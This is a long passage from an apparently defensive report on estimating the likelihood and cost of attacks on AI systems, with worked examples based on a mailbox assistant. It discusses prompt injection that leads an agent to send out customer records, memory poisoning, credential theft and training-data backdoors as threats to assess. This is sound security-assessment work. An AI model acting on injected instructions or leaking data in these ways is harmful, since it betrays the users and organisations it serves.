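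The additions do show where defenders expect trouble. Version 5.0.0 introduced techniques for planting false information in an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its configuration and sending data out through its tools. The mailbox company could use the maturity filter to find which of these techniques attackers have used, then read the case studies to see whether the victims gave their agents similar permissions. Reading them matters because Raff and colleagues took most of their eight cases from ATLAS, and only one of the eight, the tax fraud, was clearly a crime.

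### Counting incidents and votes

Incident databases seem to be a more direct source of frequencies, provided that incidents are counted rather than reports. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026, but these covered only 1,366 incidents. Counting reports would therefore overstate the number of incidents by a factor of about four.

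Most of those incidents don't help estimate how likely attacks are. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine databases and collections, with sizes updated to July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries. Many of the collections mix attacks on AI with attacks that use AI and with unethical uses that involve no attacker. For example, a deepfake of a politician and a prompt injection against a company's assistant may both appear as AI incidents, but only the injection is relevant to the assistant's security.

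Bieringer and colleagues also found that most databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations. Journalists are more likely to hear about a public embarrassment than about a fraudster who quietly gets past a filter. The search by Apruzzese and colleagues has the same weakness, since a successful evasion attack may leave nothing for a journalist to write about.

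To improve the records, Bieringer and colleagues propose separate identifiers for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents. Their scheme also records the affected model and how the organisation was using it. The European standards body ETSI has adopted it as the basis for a reporting standard. EU law will require some AI providers to report serious incidents, which will probably raise the recorded total whether or not attacks increase. To estimate likelihood from that total, assessors will still need to know how many systems were running.

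Where records are poor, organisations often ask experts instead. OWASP's 2026 list of language-model risks reportedly gives practitioners' votes a weight of 75% and a collection of 6,639 recorded incidents a weight of 25%. To see what such a weighting does, suppose risk A scores 90 out of 100 in the votes and 10 on incidents, while risk B scores 40 in the votes and 100 on incidents:

Risk A = 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70

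Risk B = 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55

Risk A ranks higher, although B has a far worse record. This can be reasonable if incidents of type A usually go unnoticed and the voters know it. But votes may also reflect what people have read. In their survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that those who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Having experienced a circumvention made no statistically significant difference to how worried they were. A high rank based mainly on votes is therefore a good reason to investigate a risk, but an assessment should not treat it as a likelihood.

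### What an absence of attacks is worth

Many companies have no recorded attacks on their AI systems. How strongly this suggests that attacks are unlikely depends on how many systems they have monitored, for how long and how well.

Suppose attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* per system-year, which is one system running for one year. The chance of no attacks in *n* system-years is e^(−rn). A 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

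e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

If 300 system-years pass without an attack, the 95% upper bound on the attack rate is 3/300, or about 1% a year. At any higher rate, a run that long without attacks would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, so the bound is not a best guess.

The calculation assumes that defenders notice every attack. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes

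r ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If one attack in ten is noticed, 300 system-years with no recorded attacks give an upper bound on the attack rate of 3/(300 × 0.1), or about 10% a year. The table shows this bound as attacks per 100 system-years.

| System-years with no recorded attack | All attacks noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed | One in a hundred noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
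| 300 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

Systems that outsiders cannot reach should not count towards the total system-years. If only 34.6% of systems are open to black-box attack, as in the 2023 survey, only about 104 of the 300 system-years provide evidence about such attacks. The bound for exposed systems is then 2.9 attacks per 100 system-years if defenders notice every attack, and 29 if they notice one in ten.

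A company can estimate the share of attacks it notices by attacking itself. If it sends its mailbox assistant 20 harmless test injections and its staff or filters catch two, the estimate is 10%, but with so few tests the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. For 300 quiet system-years, the bound would then be between about 3 and 80 attacks per 100 system-years. More tests would narrow the range, provided they were as well hidden as real attacks.

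Another method is to look for attacks that nobody noticed at the time. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions, which gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If the company checks 300 randomly chosen emails and finds no injections, it can be 95% confident that injections make up no more than about 1% of its email. A mailbox that receives 50,000 emails a year could therefore be getting up to 500 injections, so the 1% figure should not be read as the chance of an attack this year.

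The formula also assumes that attacks are independent and that their rate stays constant. Both assumptions are weak for language models, because attackers can reuse one working prompt against many similar assistants. A period without attacks is therefore a poor guide to the risk after someone publishes a new injection. Three hundred companies might go a year without an attack, then all receive the same injection in the week after its publication.

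With perfect detection, one recorded attack in 300 system-years raises the bound only from about 1% to about 1.6%. The attack may still justify a larger revision if it reveals a new motive or a method that others can easily copy.

Small companies rarely have enough experience for an absence of recorded attacks to reassure them. Suppose the mailbox company and 19 similar firms share their records and find no attacks in a year. If they would notice one attack in ten, the upper bound on the attack rate is 3/(20 × 0.1), or 1.5 attacks per system each year. Their records are consistent with every assistant having been attacked. These firms would have no grounds for treating an attack as unlikely, though NIST observed that some organisations treat events nobody has seen that way.

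## Combining the inputs into a risk estimate

After studying motive, effort and past attacks, an assessor has to turn that evidence into an estimate for each attack so the company can compare the attacks. Researchers mainly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built two methods for doing this with machine learning systems. Both use detailed information about access and success rates, but neither estimates how often anyone will attempt an attack.

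### Weights from paired comparisons

Bitton and colleagues wanted a severity score for attacks on models, similar to CVSS, so they had to decide how much each feature of an attack should count. Because people are bad at weighing many features at once, the researchers used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which experts compare two features at a time. For example, experts judge which is harder for an attacker to get, data resembling the training data or control over what a sensor records, and rate how much harder on a nine-level scale.

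Suppose an expert says that the model file is three times as hard to get as the training data, which is twice as hard to get as the ability to query the model. The difficulties are in the ratio 6:2:1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the same expert also says that the file is only twice as hard to get as queries, the answers contradict each other. Bitton and colleagues measured such contradictions and asked experts to revise their answers if there were too many. Comparing every pair of the 17 kinds of access and knowledge would take 136 questions, so the researchers sorted them into a hierarchy of groups and asked for comparisons only within each level.

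Eight experts completed the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.6 counts as strong. The table gives their average weights.

| Group | Total | Largest weights | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | 0.39 | The model file 0.144, the model's predictions 0.040 | Sensor data 0.008, data similar to the training data 0.004 |
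| Knowledge the attacker needs | 0.10 | The exact model 0.031, the raw data 0.025 | Statistical properties of the data 0.004, the general task 0.002 |
| Obstacles in the system | 0.24 | Trials of each new model on live data 0.095, feature extraction 0.075 | Data validation 0.055, a basic system 0.013 |
| Impact | 0.17 | Disclosing information 0.081, tampering 0.066 | Denial of service 0.024 |

The remaining 0.09 or so presumably belongs to the attack's success rate. Features in the first three groups make an attack harder and so lower its severity, while impact raises it. Extraction by querying was the most severe attack, scoring 8.0 out of 10, and white-box poisoning was the least severe, scoring 5.6. Because this range is narrow, the scores, like other weighted averages, do little to separate the attacks.

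Poisoning scored low because the experts thought write access to training data was hard to get. That may still be true of a bank's private records, but later poisoning research showed that attackers can cheaply get altered data into public web datasets. The weights went out of date even though the experts had strongly agreed on them.

### Tracing a route through a network

A severity score covers a single attack, but an attacker may need to break into two ordinary computers before reaching a model. An *attack graph* maps such routes. It starts from facts about a network, such as which machines can connect to each other and which have known flaws, and applies rules about what those facts would let an attacker do. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, and several routes may lead to the same goal.

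MulVAL, an open-source tool, draws these graphs automatically from network scans and vulnerability databases. Bitton and colleagues added rules for machine learning. Under one rule, an attacker can poison a regularly retrained model if they can write to its training data and have similar data of their own.

They tried the rules on a small, deliberately vulnerable network. A web server and a prediction service face the internet, while a database of training data sits behind a second firewall. One route to making the model give a wrong answer has three uncertain steps:

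1. The attacker exploits a flaw in the web server and takes control of it (probability 0.71).
2. The second firewall lets the web server connect to the database, where the attacker exploits another flaw to alter the training data (0.61).
3. The model retrains within the hour and learns from the poisoned data (0.35).

The likelihood is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35, or about 0.15. Bitton and colleagues give the attack an impact of 0.66, so the risk is 0.10. On the other route, the attacker poses as a customer and adjusts an input until the model gets it wrong. That attack has a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so its risk is 0.20. The simpler attack therefore ranks higher, even though its impact is half as large.

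The ranking is plausible, but the probabilities are poorly supported. For ordinary flaws, they are the weights that an old version of CVSS gives to low, medium and high complexity, which nobody derived from counts of attacks. Bitton and colleagues reuse these weights for attacks on models, according to how well the attack performs. (Their printed equation gives the best-performing attacks the lowest probability, but their worked example does the opposite, which makes more sense.) No step that exploits a vulnerability can have a probability below 0.35, so a route with three such steps always gets at least 4%, even if nobody has any reason to take it.

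The map is useful even without the numbers. For example, if the website doesn't need the training data, the company can close the first route by changing one firewall rule.

Attack graphs also suit AI agents, which pass text and permissions between tools. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications built from several language-model agents and tested it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder. They also started a database that records each attack's success rate, the model version it worked on, and the tools and permissions involved. A graph of the mailbox assistant could combine those success rates with the company's own settings, although a rate measured on an older model may no longer apply.

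### FRAME's formulas

FRAME, the risk-assessment tool by Shapira and colleagues, ranks attacks on a single model. The system's owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about what that person could do. The questions include how easily the attacker could alter the training data and what feedback they would get from the model. FRAME turns each answer into a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the numbers that matter for a given attack:

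F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

It then takes the logarithm and rescales the result:

Feasibility = (log(F + ε) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

"Lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest logarithms among the attacks on the list, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

FRAME multiplies feasibility by a success rate from published research to get a likelihood. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, then combines them:

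Overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

Risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact

For example, suppose a company uses FRAME to assess its spam filter. The attacks are all digital, and the numbers in this table are invented.

| Attack | F | Feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Poisoning | 0.05 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
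| Extraction | 0.005 | 0 | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |

Poisoning gets a feasibility of 0.5 because, on a logarithmic scale, 0.05 is halfway between 0.005 and 0.5. Its risk is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6.

The impact column follows Shapira and colleagues' description, in which impact rises with the severity of the harm. Their printed formula does the reverse:

Impact = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

where each *s* is the severity of one consequence, from 0 to 1. A single consequence with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, while one with a severity of 0.2 gives 0.8. Subtracting the whole product from 1 would fix this. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because in the published results the top-ranked attacks are mostly the ones that system owners considered most harmful. Shapira and colleagues had posted no correction by 28 August 2025, four days after the paper came out, so anyone who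 builds a tool from the formulas should check this one.

### What FRAME's scores leave out

FRAME's likelihood assumes that the chosen attacker attempts an attack. The questionnaire covers how easily the attacker could act, but not whether they would want to or how often they would try. The result is closest to the likelihood of success given an attempt. A spam filter that faces a million evasion attempts a year could get the same score as one that faces none.

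Rescaling also makes each score depend on the other attacks in the list. In the example, extraction gets a risk of 0, although it is possible and works half the time. If the company adds a fourth attack that is impossible, and ε is one in a million, the new attack gets the lowest score. The risk from extraction then rises from 0 to 1.0 and the risk from poisoning from 1.6 to 2.6, even though the spam filter hasn't changed. If the company instead makes all three original attacks ten times less feasible, their scores stay the same. The scores can help to rank attacks on one system, but not to judge whether that system is safer than another or safer than it was last year.

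The success rates are another weak point. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers in FRAME's dataset and cybersecurity for 21%. When FRAME finds no close match for a system, it widens the search and gives less weight to the looser matches. An owner of a text model may therefore get an estimate based partly on attacks on image classifiers. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the data from the papers, then checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. FRAME's list of attacks has no separate entry for prompt injection, the main threat to the mailbox assistant.

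FRAME also overstates how much a defence helps. To account for adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old risk by the attack's success rate after training. In their example, a risk of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old risk already includes the old success rate. If the old rate was 60%, the defence has halved it, so the risk should fall to 3.0. Under their method, even a defence that left the success rate at 60% would appear to cut the risk to 3.6.

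Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems: two that rank reviews and products for online shops, one that ranks product images, one that detects malicious email, one that directs mobile-network traffic and one that controls a satellite's beams. The people who worked on each system generally agreed with the most serious attacks on FRAME's list. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then rated FRAME's accuracy, giving scores of 8 to 10 out of 10, with an average of 9. For individual attacks in the top five, the average was 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

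These ratings are weak evidence because everyone saw FRAME's answers before judging them, and agreeing with a plausible ranking is easier than producing the same one independently. The three experts also discussed each system and gave joint ratings, so there were six group opinions rather than 18 separate ones. They did sometimes disagree with the tool, giving one of its top five attacks for the product-ranking system only 2 out of 10 for relevance. In a better test, the experts would rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's list. Even that would only compare FRAME with expert opinion, since the study had no record of real attacks on these systems.

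### Estimating attempts, success and loss

Some newer scoring methods also treat ease of attack as likelihood. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) rates likelihood from 1, for attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, to 5, for attacks that almost anyone can run with automated tools. Direct prompt injection gets a 5, so the canteen tool would too if it were on the public web. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) avoids this confusion by stating that it does not estimate intent or frequency and that its feasibility results are not probabilities.

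An alternative is to estimate the missing quantity directly. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method in ordinary cybersecurity, breaks risk into how often losses happen and how large they are. The first part depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar breakdown for harm involving AI. In its simplest form:

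Expected loss per year = attempts per year × P(success per attempt) × loss per success

Unlike a score out of 10, this risk estimate is an amount of money, so the company can compare it with the price of a defence. The estimate can also prove wrong, and the company may discover the error if it keeps records.

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of estimate to attacks on machine learning. For a ransomware attack on a machine learning system, it calculates an average loss of about $1.6 million a year, with a small chance of a much larger loss. The accuracy of these figures depends on the accuracy of the likelihoods and losses used.

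### A worked assessment of the mailbox assistant

All the numbers in this assessment are invented. The event being assessed is a prompt injection that, within the next year, makes the assistant send customer records to an outsider.

The company expects about ten fraudsters to try, which would mean about 20 attempts if each sends two emails, or about 200 if each sends 20.

An attempt succeeds only if it gets through three steps. The spam filter lets through half of the malicious emails, the model follows the instructions in one in ten of those, and a check on outgoing mail misses one in five of the resulting leaks. The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%. Each rate after the first has to be based on emails that passed the previous step, because an email good enough to get past the filter may also be better at fooling the model.

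Investigating the breach, telling customers and losing some of them would cost €50,000. The company would switch the assistant off after the first breach, so it counts at most one breach a year.

The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance of a breach.

| Attempts per year | Chance of a breach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | €1,000 |
| 20 | 18% | €9,100 |
| 200 | 87% | €43,300 |

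The assistant, its defences and the success rate are the same in every row. A method that leaves out the number of attempts would give all three rows the same rating, although a breach is unlikely in the first and probable in the last.

The company doesn't know any of these inputs exactly, so it asks an expert to give each one a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Input | Low | High |
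|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 200 |
| Success per attempt | 0.2% | 5% |
| Loss from a breach | €10,000 | €250,000 |

A computer can combine the ranges by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It draws a random value for each input, works out whether a breach happens that year and what it costs, and repeats this thousands of times. This example uses lognormal distributions, which suit quantities that could easily be several times higher or lower than expected.

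A breach happens in about half of the simulated years. The average loss is about €41,000 a year, but one year in 20 costs more than about €175,000. A company that could not survive a loss of that size should pay more attention to it than to the average.

The 50% chance of a breach also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The chance is about 8% if the success rate and the number of attempts are both near the low end of their ranges, and about 99% if both are near the high end. These figures cover the middle 90% of the simulated values. The company can narrow the range by testing the assistant. If it sends 1,000 varied injections and ten succeed, the success rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, at least for attackers who write similar emails.

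But even if the company knew that the success rate was exactly 1%, the chance of a breach could still be anywhere from 18% to 87%, depending on the number of attempts. The company can't learn that number by testing the model. It needs evidence about attackers, such as the injections it finds in a random sample of its email.

The simulation draws each input independently. This may be too optimistic, because a published exploit can raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. A more careful simulation would link the two so that high values tend to occur together.

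### How well experts estimate the inputs

Because there are so few records of attacks, most of these inputs have to come from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this by noting that the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants. The comparison supports asking experts in a structured way, but it is imperfect because attackers adapt, unlike plant components such as valves.

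The most relevant evidence on such estimates comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which studies criminals who use AI to attack other systems, not attacks on AI itself. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change one type of attack, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again.

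The experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage) than about the probability of success. They also differed greatly in how sure they were of their estimates. Some of the greater disagreement about quantities is unavoidable, because a probability cannot go above 1 and a number of attempts has no such limit. Two experts who put the chance of success at 0.1% and 10% look close together on a scale from 0 to 1, but that difference changes the risk estimate by a factor of 100. Still, the result suggests that the number of attempts, which FRAME and similar methods leave out, is also among the hardest inputs to estimate.

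Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and their estimates showed less uncertainty overall. A company that used models to save time might therefore get a lower estimate of risk with a misleadingly narrow range.

The way a company combines its experts' answers also affects the risk estimate. Suppose one expert expects 20 attempts on the mailbox assistant and another expects 200, and both put the success rate at 1%. Averaging their estimates gives 110 attempts and a 67% chance of a breach. Murray and colleagues instead run the simulation separately for each expert and then pool the results. Here, the separate results are 18% and 87%, which average to about 52%. This method also keeps both original answers visible, so the company can see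 that the experts disagree only about the number of attempts and ask them why.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet. Their study measured how much experts differ, and experts who agree can all be wrong. A company can roughly check its own experts' accuracy by asking each for 90% ranges on 20 facts that it can look up, such as how many emails the mailbox received last month. About 18 of each expert's ranges should contain the right answer. If only ten do, that expert's ranges for attempts and losses are probably too narrow as well.

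## Deciding on defences from a likelihood estimate

A company can often choose a defence without knowing exactly how likely an attack is. It only needs to know whether the likelihood is high enough for the defence to pay for itself:

(P(breach without the defence) − P(breach with it)) × loss > cost of the defence

In the worked assessment, a breach of the mailbox assistant would cost €50,000, and its likelihood ranged from 18% with 20 attempts a year to 87% with 200. Suppose that removing the assistant's permission to forward messages would prevent nearly all breaches and cost €500 a year in extra staff work. This saves money if the likelihood of a breach is above about 1%, so the company can go ahead without knowing how many attempts to expect. If it needs to keep the permission, it could pay someone €30,000 a year to check every forwarded message. That saves money only if the likelihood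 is above about 60%, so the decision depends on the number of attempts.

Other defences have a cost that is easier to overlook, because they make the model slightly worse at its ordinary work.

### When a robust model pays for itself

A *robust* model is one that attackers cannot easily fool. Training a model to be robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the company pays for the defence on every input but benefits only when someone attacks. Raff and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula. An ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and a robust one has accuracy *A* − *z*. A share *p* of all inputs are attacks. A mistake costs cₙ on an ordinary input and cₐ on an attack. The average cost per input is then

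Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The first line assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model. The second assumes that no attack fools the robust model, although it still makes its usual share of mistakes on the attackers' inputs. Setting the two costs equal and solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

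If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this simplifies to z = pA. For a spam filter with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its emails, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust filter has to be more than 94.05% accurate. At exactly 94.05%, the two filters make the same number of mistakes. Out of 10,000 emails, the ordinary filter misjudges all 100 attacks and 5% of the other 9,900, a total of 595. The robust filter misjudges 5.95% of all 10,000, which is also 595.

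(The general equation that Raff and colleagues print appears to be missing a *z*. With equal costs, it would reduce to pA = 1 instead of z = pA, the result they correctly give in the text.)

Attacks often cost more than ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may make them, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a robust model can lose before it costs more than an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

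| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

If a successful attack costs the company 100 times as much as an ordinary error and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model that is wrong more than half the time could still match the ordinary model on total cost. If attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, the robust model has to be almost as accurate as the ordinary one. The company therefore needs a good estimate of *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, which is hard to get when attacks are rare. To be confident that *p* is below 0.01%, it would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen emails and find no attacks.

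Training costs raise the bar further. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. With equal error costs, a robust model prevents pA − z mistakes per input. If the extra training costs *D* and the model handles *N* inputs before the next retraining, it pays when each mistake costs more than

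D / (N × (pA − z))

Suppose that robust training costs an extra €45,000 and lowers the spam filter's accuracy by half a point, and that 1% of emails are attacks. Over a million emails, the robust filter prevents 4,500 mistakes, so it is worth the money if each mistake costs more than €10. Over the mailbox company's 50,000 emails a year, it prevents only 225 mistakes, so each would have to cost more than €200. Robust training therefore makes more sense for a provider that can spread the cost over many customers.

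### What the formula leaves out

Both assumptions about attack success favour the robust filter. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If only a third of attacks fool the ordinary filter, the limit on lost accuracy falls from 0.95 points to about 0.3. It falls further if some attacks also fool the robust filter.

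The formula also treats *p* as fixed. Attackers may send more attacks if they find the ordinary filter easy to fool, and the formula then understates the benefit of robustness. If a robust filter only makes them switch to attacking by telephone, the formula overstates the benefit.

Raff and colleagues chose the values of *p* by judgement. They treated evasion by attackers with limited knowledge as realistic but set *p* close to zero for every kind of poisoning, partly because they thought attackers would have to alter a lot of data. The later finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor weakens that judgement.

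They advise most companies against robust models, partly because they think robustness helps most when the ordinary model is inaccurate, which is also when losing more accuracy is least acceptable. But their own formula implies that robustness helps more when the ordinary model is accurate. The limit pA rises with *A*, because an attack does more damage when the model would otherwise have been right.

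### Defences outside the model

The better argument against robust models is that other defences can reduce attacks without lowering accuracy. Suppose the company accepts email only from registered customers, and this cuts attacks from 1% of emails to 0.1%. The ordinary filter then makes about 510 mistakes per 10,000 emails instead of 595. Even a robust filter that lost no accuracy would make 500 mistakes at the original attack rate.

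Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to restrict access, such as asking for a credit card or adding hand-written rules that an input must also satisfy. A provider can also look for customers whose behaviour makes no sense. For example, a translation customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs that do not include French may be copying the model. Frequent retraining can help, because an attack designed for the old model may fail on the new one. Retraining is less reassuring for language models, because their weaknesses often carry over to the new model.

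Raff and colleagues propose defending against poisoning with a digital signature for each training example and its label. The signature would reveal any later change and let the developer return to a clean copy. But it protects data only after the data is signed. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces an image before the developer downloads it, the developer will sign the altered image.

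To protect private training data, they recommend *differential privacy*, which adds carefully chosen randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person's record. The randomness lowers accuracy somewhat, but the developer can adjust how much.

These defences have drawbacks too. A credit-card check puts off honest customers, and it does not protect a product that attackers can take home and study. Raff and colleagues reviewed cases and found that robust training was one of the few workable defences for a virus scanner that runs on customers' own computers. They also recommend it for the highest-risk models of governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They advise everyone else to include robustness in long-term plans, because they expect attacks on the model to become the easiest remaining route as companies close the others.

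### A decision tree instead of a score

Many companies cannot estimate *p* at all, but they can still use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which does not require it. The assessor works through a decision tree of a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action instead of a score. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed SSVC to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. "Stakeholder-specific" means that the tree depends on who is deciding, since a software maker decides whether to write a patch and its customers decide when to install it.

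The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) maintains the method. For an organisation that uses a product, CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* asks four questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability? | No evidence, public method, active exploitation |
| How exposed is the system? | Small, controlled, open |
| Can attackers reliably automate the attack? | No, yes |
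| How badly would it affect people's safety and the organisation's work? | Low, medium, high, very high |

Each of the 72 combinations leads to one of four outcomes. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting sooner, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means putting all resources into the problem. Forty-two combinations lead to "scheduled" and only three to "immediate".

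The mailbox assistant counts as open, because CERT/CC lists email servers as an example of systems anyone can reach. The attack is probably automatable, since a fraudster can send the same prompt to hundreds of companies. However, an attack that works one time in ten is only loosely "reliable".

| Evidence of exploitation | Low impact | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
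| Public method | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active exploitation | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

A leak of order histories would probably have a low or medium impact, depending on how much money customers then lost to scam calls. The decision therefore depends on whether exploitation is active, which depends on how the vulnerability is defined. If it is prompt injection in general, attackers already use it, and the company should act out of cycle. If it is the weakness in this particular assistant, only a public attack method exists, and the work can wait for regular maintenance. SSVC does not settle which definition to use, because it assumes that each vulnerability is a separate flaw with its own patch.

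The broader reading also gives a poor result for the canteen tool. If the tool were on the public web, it would be open to an automatable attack that people are using somewhere, so the company should work overtime to protect it, even though only a menu is at risk. CERT/CC's description of the tree lists a vulnerability's usefulness to an attacker as an input, but the table of outcomes covers only whether attackers can automate the attack. A company can correct the result by changing the outcome for that combination of inputs. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the process, but advises them not to change the definitions of the inputs.

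With no patch to install, the company has to reduce the risk another way or accept it. CERT/CC notes that a defence may change one of the answers and so lower the priority. Suppose exploitation is active and the impact is medium. If the assistant reads only emails from verified customers, its exposure falls from open to controlled, but the outcome is still "out-of-cycle". If each fraudster also has to buy something first, they can no longer automate the attack cheaply, and the outcome drops to "scheduled". CERT/CC warns that such a reduction lasts only until someone changes the rule.

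The Copilot flaw that let a hidden instruction leak company data shows how much judgement the answers involve. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA recorded no exploitation, an automatable attack and a "total" technical impact. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that three days earlier CISA had rated the impact "partial". Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also gave the flaw different CVSS scores, 9.3 and 7.5. They rated its exploitability the same but disagreed about the harm.

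Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In November 2026, EPSS still gave a 7% chance that someone would try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A Copilot customer could better prepare for the next such flaw by limiting which documents the assistant can read.

### Unlikely attacks with severe harm

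Suppose a company has two weaknesses. One has a 20% chance of causing a €50,000 loss this year, and the other has a 0.1% chance of causing a €10 million loss that would bankrupt it. The expected loss is €10,000 in both cases, so people who spend by expected loss would pay up to the same amount to remove either. Those who assume that attackers will exploit any known weakness would fix the second one first and spend far more on it.

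The main argument for using expected loss is that budgets are limited. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* notes that patching every known vulnerability has always taken more effort than software makers have available. Money spent defending against an attack that never happens can't be spent on defending against one that does. If defenders assume that every attack will happen, they can rank attacks only by harm, as with the FDA's option of setting every probability to one.

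The argument is stronger for AI, because a company cannot patch an algorithm-level vulnerability. Taken literally, a rule to fix every known weakness would forbid most uses of machine learning. The rule works for ordinary software partly because people read it narrowly. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government regulations call for agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which requires a CVE. The weakness in gradient descent has no CVE, so on this reading the rule does not cover it.

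Those who assume exploitation reply that the 0.1% is a guess. If the true figure is 2%, the expected loss is €200,000, 20 times the company's estimate. A weakness that defenders have dismissed can also become exploitable, as the PHP bugs did. And expected loss is a poor guide for a company that a single loss would bankrupt.

Supporters of expected loss can answer much of this within their own method. If the company is 90% sure that the likelihood is 0.1% and sees a 10% chance that it is 2%, the average is 0.29%, and the expected loss rises to €29,000. The company should then be willing to spend nearly three times as much, but not an unlimited amount. It can also give extra weight to losses it could not survive.

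Another objection to expected loss is that a manager who does not want to pay for a defence can always find a reason to lower an uncertain probability. A fixed rule prevents this, but a company that has to fix every weakness it knows about has a reason not to look for any.

The two sides often recommend the same thing. A defence that costs €5,000 and would prevent the €10 million loss pays for itself if the likelihood is above 0.05%, so both sides would buy it. They disagree when a defence is expensive, the harm is severe and there is little evidence about attackers. SSVC takes a middle position. Even with no evidence of exploitation, it recommends acting out of cycle if the impact is very high, the system is open and attackers can automate the attack.

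Assuming that an AI system will be exploited makes most sense when a company is deciding what the model may do. A company that assumes someone will eventually fool its assistant will not let it issue large refunds on its own. This limit costs little and works however the attack is worded. Expected loss is a better guide to how much to spend on defences such as monitoring and robust training, which cost more the further a company takes them.

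### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains elements of both positions. It defines risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not tell companies to multiply the two.

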